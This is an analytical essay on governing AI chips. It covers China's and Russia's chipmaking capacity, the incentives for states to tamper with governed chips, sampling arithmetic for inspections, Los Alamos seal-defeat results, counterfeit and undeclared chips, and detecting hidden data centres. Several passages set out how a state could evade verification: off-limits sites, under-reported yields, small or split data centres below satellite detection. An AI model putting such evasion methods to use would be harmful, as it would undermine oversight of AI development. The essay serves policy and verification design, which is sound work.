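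The Gulf states have the money to build a factory, but the Yerevan plant suggests that money may not be enough. A factory also needs suppliers of very pure materials, engineers who have run the process before, and toolmakers willing to service the machines. Even a laboratory with the 200 ion-beam instruments of the worked case needs far less.

Even the states with leading-edge factories depend on one another. TSMC and Samsung use EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan could in principle order TSMC to make ungoverned chips, but it would risk losing the maintenance that keeps the factories running. The United States would risk less, because it designs most of the leading chips and supplies much of the other equipment. A rule that every leading manufacturer enforced would therefore be hardest to impose on the United States, which is also the country most likely to propose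 it.

Weak factories hurt a state less if it wants fewer chips. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects, but expected other users, including Soviet allies, to go short. China may be in a similar position. A production run of 750,000 chips would fill seven clusters of 100,000, about the size that leading AI developers use for training. If each Huawei chip did only half as much useful work as the Nvidia chip it replaced, the run would still match three such clusters of Nvidia chips.

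So even a perfect lock on imported chips might not stop the Chinese government from carrying out one top-priority training project, if it could overcome the problems DeepSeek reportedly had. The lock would do more to limit how many companies could train large models at once and how many people could use them. Russia could not count on its own factories to supply the chips for even one such project.

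### When China might catch up

The most confident forecast that China would catch up soon came from Patel and colleagues, who argued in September 2023 that American controls had failed. They expected Huawei and SMIC to have a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, with large AI chips not much later. They also expected SMIC to produce significant volumes of Chinese-designed chips as good as Nvidia's A100, then three years old, within two years. They considered chips better than the H100 "well within sight".

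That forecast has been more accurate about design than about quantity. Huawei's chips compare well with the H200 by some measures, which is better than Patel and colleagues predicted for 2025. Whether SMIC has reached 5 nanometres depends on whether its N+3 process counts as 5-nanometre. But TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's 2025 chips, and the 950PR did not reach customers even as samples until January 2026. Large volumes from SMIC are therefore at least a year later than Patel and colleagues expected.

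People who expect a longer gap point to parts of the supply chain that a good chip design cannot replace. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2025 that the hardware China could make was years behind American designs, and that the big question was whether Chinese factories could meet demand. Building a domestic supply of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would take longer than building a good processor, and Nvidia will keep improving its chips in the meantime.

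The Soviet record seems to support the longer forecasts, but China differs from the Soviet Union in the ways Miller considers most important. China has an enormous civilian market, and its chip companies have long traded with foreign suppliers. Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC was buying Western machines supposedly for less advanced chips and using them to make 7-nanometre ones, and that it had hired engineers who had worked in Taiwan. Chinese managers also have reasons to care whether customers like their products, while the CIA found that Soviet managers often had no such reasons. The Soviet case is a better guide to Russia's prospects, or to how China would fare if it lost access to foreign equipment.

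The gap in quantity might close if SMIC reaches its planned 100,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues' calculation implies that this would produce about 33 million large dies a year. If only a quarter of the wafers went to AI chips and the yield was half what they assumed, SMIC would still make about 4 million dies for AI chips. That would be enough for 2 million two-die chips a year, roughly as many as the H200s that Chinese companies ordered for 2026.

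Those 2 million chips would need about 12 million stacks of HBM if each used six, as the H200 does. CXMT had not yet begun producing HBM in volume. When it does so, and how quickly it can expand, may therefore matter more than SMIC's progress towards its much larger goal of half a million wafers a month by 2030. If SMIC and CXMT both keep to optimistic schedules, China could have enough chips to meet much of its current demand before the end of the decade, though demand will probably have grown by then.

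Foreign governments could still delay this. Patel and colleagues believed that the United States and its allies could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks" by restricting lithography machines, servicing, chemicals and most other equipment. Supporters of the Match Act argue that its limits on the sale and maintenance of chipmaking machines would make it harder for China to compete with Nvidia in the long term. The limits on maintenance may be more powerful than those on sales, because SMIC can stockpile machines and spare parts but not the foreign engineers who keep the machines working. Chinese technicians would eventually learn to do the engineers' work, but yields would probably fall in the meantime.

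## Whether a state's evasion would be noticed, and whether it would care

A state that cannot make enough chips at home may tamper with the governed chips it can buy. Whether it bothers to hide this depends on what discovery would cost. Suppose freeing the chips is worth *G* to the state, discovery would cost it *L*, and the chance of discovery is *p*. Tampering is worthwhile if

$$G > p\,L$$

If the state's loss from being discovered (*L*) is smaller than its gain from tampering (*G*), it will tamper even when discovery is certain. This is roughly the openly adversarial setting. If *L* is 20 times *G*, any chance of discovery above 5% should deter it.

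### Export controls and mutual agreements

Under export controls, *L* is mostly the value of the chips the state could otherwise have bought later. For China that value is small, because the US already withholds the best chips and Beijing has refused most of the H200s it was offered. China therefore has little reason to hide any tampering.

Countries that rely on legal imports have more to lose if caught tampering with chips. A Gulf state that had built data centres and wanted next year's chips would probably hide any tampering. CNAS recommended flexible export licences, under which a chip's security features would determine where it could be sent. An exporter that grants access country by country can also withdraw it, which gives inspections some force.

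A mutual agreement raises *L*, because each party also benefits from the other's restraint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also ban keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at those sites.

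A state that broke this agreement could face sanctions and visa bans, and other countries could act to disrupt its project. The agreement could also end, leaving its rival free to race. Evidence of tampering therefore matters much more than it does under export controls, unless the state expects to win the race before anyone can respond.

Discovery might also have milder consequences than this suggests. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying such agreements, but acknowledge that they do not analyze the response to a discovery. A government that found one altered chip might hesitate to abandon a treaty over it, and a cheater could count on that hesitation.

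The parties also want inspections to reassure them, and reassurance requires a much higher chance of discovery than deterrence does. A 5% chance of discovery might deter a state with a lot to lose, but it would do little to reassure that state's rivals.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a state has altered a share *f* of the chips on a register, and inspectors test *n* of them at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

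$$1 - (1 - f)^{n}$$

If the state has altered 1% of the chips, inspectors who test 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it has altered 0.1%, they need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. The size of the register hardly matters, so 300 tests work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

Inspectors can detect evasion sooner by spreading their tests over the year. If they test 25 chips a month instead of 300 in one annual visit, they have a 53% chance of detecting it within three months and still have a 95% chance by the end of the year.

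A careful state will alter as few chips as it can, so the number of tests needed depends on how few altered chips are enough to break the rules. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. The table applies the same speed to a register of a million chips. Its three limits come from the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

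| Largest training run allowed | Altered chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of a million chips | Tests for a 95% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 32 | 0.003% | About 90,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 317 | 0.03% | About 9,400 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 31,700 | 3.2% | About 95 |

Real chips do not run at full speed all year, so a state would need somewhat more of them and inspectors would need somewhat fewer tests. Even so, random testing is practical for enforcing the loosest limit but hopeless for the strictest, which is the one in MIRI's draft. The draft's plan for continuous access therefore makes more sense than occasional visits would.

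The arithmetic assumes that the register is complete, that inspectors can test any chip they choose, and that the test recognises an altered chip.

No government has a complete register of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing chips when they wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They propose that countries declare their data centres and chips, and that inspectors then check that a random sample of the chips is there.

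Free access may be even harder to get. Some data centres run a government's classified networks, and Scher and Thiergart expect inspections there to be politically difficult. If a state kept all its altered chips at an off-limits site, inspectors could test every other chip in the country without finding an altered one.

An unreliable test weakens the result quickly. If it recognises an altered chip with probability *q*, the chance of finding at least one becomes

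$$1 - (1 - q f)^{n}$$

If 1% of the chips are altered and *q*, the chance that a test catches an altered chip, is 10%, 300 tests have only a 26% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors need about 3,000 tests to get back to 95%. If the test also wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips, a sample of 300 produces about three false alarms, as many as the altered chips it contains on average. The cheating state could then say that any altered chips the test flagged were false alarms too.

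Taking a chip apart may be the best test, but it destroys the chip. At $30,000 per chip, testing a sample of 300 this way would cost $9 million, and the 9,400 tests in the middle row of the table would cost about $280 million.

### What happened when a laboratory tested seals

Inspectors would prefer to look at the outside of a sealed enclosure. There is a lot of evidence on how well seals work, because a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat them. The seals, all meant to show signs of tampering, included adhesive tapes, wire loops, metal cables, bolts and a few electronic devices.

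The team's 1995 article *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The researchers defeated all 79. Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* and defeated all of them. A practised person working alone needed 4.3 minutes on average. Defeat times ranged from three seconds to 125 minutes, and the average cost was $56.

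On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the time an attacker needed to defeat it. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, report defeating a further 198 seals and finding that high-tech ones were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

The largest set of results, from a talk by Johnston (2006) in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, covers 244 seal designs. Attackers spent a median of 43 seconds at the container. In the cost formula used for laboratory attacks on chips, both *F* and *c* were tiny. The median attack took 12 minutes to devise, required $5 worth of tools and supplies, and cost 9 cents to repeat. About 19% of the seals played some part in nuclear safeguards, the system that Ansari takes as his model for chips.

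These results are less worrying for governed chips than they look. A state that gets past a seal must still alter the chip and leave it working. The Los Alamos team also counted a seal as defeated if its usual inspection would have missed the intrusion, so a better inspection might have caught some of the attacks. Johnston and Garcia thought that small, cheap changes would make many seals much harder to defeat, and that guards who knew the likely attacks would notice far more, but Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made such changes.

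Some tamper-evident designs also avoid the main weakness of an ordinary seal, which must preserve evidence of an intrusion until someone inspects it. Before then, an intruder can hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. Johnston describes more than 20 "anti-evidence" seals that his laboratory developed. Each stores information when installed and erases it if it detects tampering, so an intruder would have to recreate the erased information.

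The flexHEG enclosure uses the same principle when it erases its signing key. The Los Alamos results are therefore weak evidence against a finished flexHEG, but much stronger evidence against its early versions, which might depend partly on ordinary seals.

### Whether inspectors know what the chip should look like

An intact enclosure does not prove that the chip inside is sound. Gloria Z, who wrote as a MIRI governance fellow but not on the institute's behalf, thinks the biggest obstacle to using trusted execution environments in a treaty is that hardware is hard to audit. Outsiders cannot check a chip the way a reproducible build lets them check software, because they cannot see its design, supply chain or manufacture. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* adds that users must trust the physical chip as well as the manufacturer's honesty.

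To recognise an altered chip, inspectors need to know what an unaltered one looks like. American inspectors could get this information from Nvidia, but under export controls a hostile buyer would not let them in. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors might get into American data centres but still depend on an American company for this information. Fully open designs would remove much of this dependence, though Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of its best processor.

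Gloria Z is fairly optimistic and expects effort and openness to solve many of the problems, but proving that a data centre has declared all its work has no settled solution. An attestation usually describes one protected program and the environment it runs in. The owner could run a second program on the same chip without declaring it, and an inspector who took the chip apart would find nothing wrong.

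Gloria Z expects that a cheater would first look for checks that people no longer do properly, such as neglected updates. The Los Alamos work suggests the same, since Johnston concluded that defeating seals is mostly about fooling people.

### Counterfeit and undeclared chips

Sampling from a register can find an altered chip because the chip is on the register, but even the largest sample will never include a chip that nobody declared. A state can also put a counterfeit in place of a registered chip that it is using somewhere else.

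| What is wrong | Is it on the register? | Useful checks | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered chip | Yes | Examine the enclosure, or take apart a random sample | An alteration that inspectors do not recognise |
| Counterfeit | Under the real chip's identity | Ask it to sign with its secret key, or set it a timed calculation | A stolen key passes the signing test |
| Undeclared chip | No | Factory records, power use, spying and whistleblowers | A small or well-hidden site |
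| Genuine chip doing undeclared work | Yes | Compare declared work with power and network use, and rerun some of it | A discrepancy too small to notice |

Scher and Thiergart list counting chips, confirming their identities and looking for tampering as separate tasks. They warn that ordinary serial numbers will not stop a determined counterfeiter, so each chip needs a protected key or a physically unclonable function. If the state has extracted the key, inspectors could give the chip a calculation that a cheap substitute could not finish in time, but this would not expose a substitute as fast as the real chip.

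Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for undeclared chips in a declared data centre by comparing its power use with what the declared chips should need. This works best for large discrepancies. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and another 100 chips would add only about 1%. A mixture of old and new chips, or of AI chips and ordinary ones, makes the expected power use less certain.

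### Secret factories and hidden data centres

A state with a secret chip factory could avoid all these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory that can make the best AI chips is too large and complicated to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart also think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build.

Known factories are easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make the most advanced chips, and propose sending inspectors to audit their stocks, install cameras and interview employees. They think the world could set this up in less than a year if governments were determined enough, but have low confidence in such estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. None of this applies under export controls, which leave China's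 factories free to make ungoverned chips openly.

An inspected factory could still lie about how many of its chips work. Patel and colleagues' figures imply about 56 large dies per wafer. A factory that processed 20,000 wafers a month could hide more than 130,000 good dies a year by reporting a yield of 50% when the true figure was 51%. Inspectors would have to account for the rejects as carefully as for the finished chips. They could also check the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which the hidden dies would need too.

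Hidden data centres are harder to find than factories. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting them will be the first part of a verification system to fail as the computing power needed to break an agreement falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have them. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

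The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, which tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide its sites would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state deliberately concealed its sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think it would be difficult to hide one at the top of that range.

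At the speed Gloria Z assumes, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. It would take 12 days to pass 10²⁵ and more than three years to pass 10²⁷. Satellites alone are therefore much too weak to enforce the stricter limits.

A state could also divide the work between several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, each needing only about 6 megawatts. They think a state that wanted to break an agreement would pay for this even if it made training 30% more expensive. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding the data centres.

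Tracking chips from the factory would miss those already made. The research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that companies worldwide had 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and it could trace 15.7 million of them to their owners. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those may belong to ordinary businesses that never announced their purchases, but a million chips would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

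If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to find these older ones only once, when the agreement began. Any they missed might become more dangerous over time, because better training methods would let the same chips produce more capable AI until they wore out. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into such methods, but a few researchers with laptops are harder to find than a data centre.
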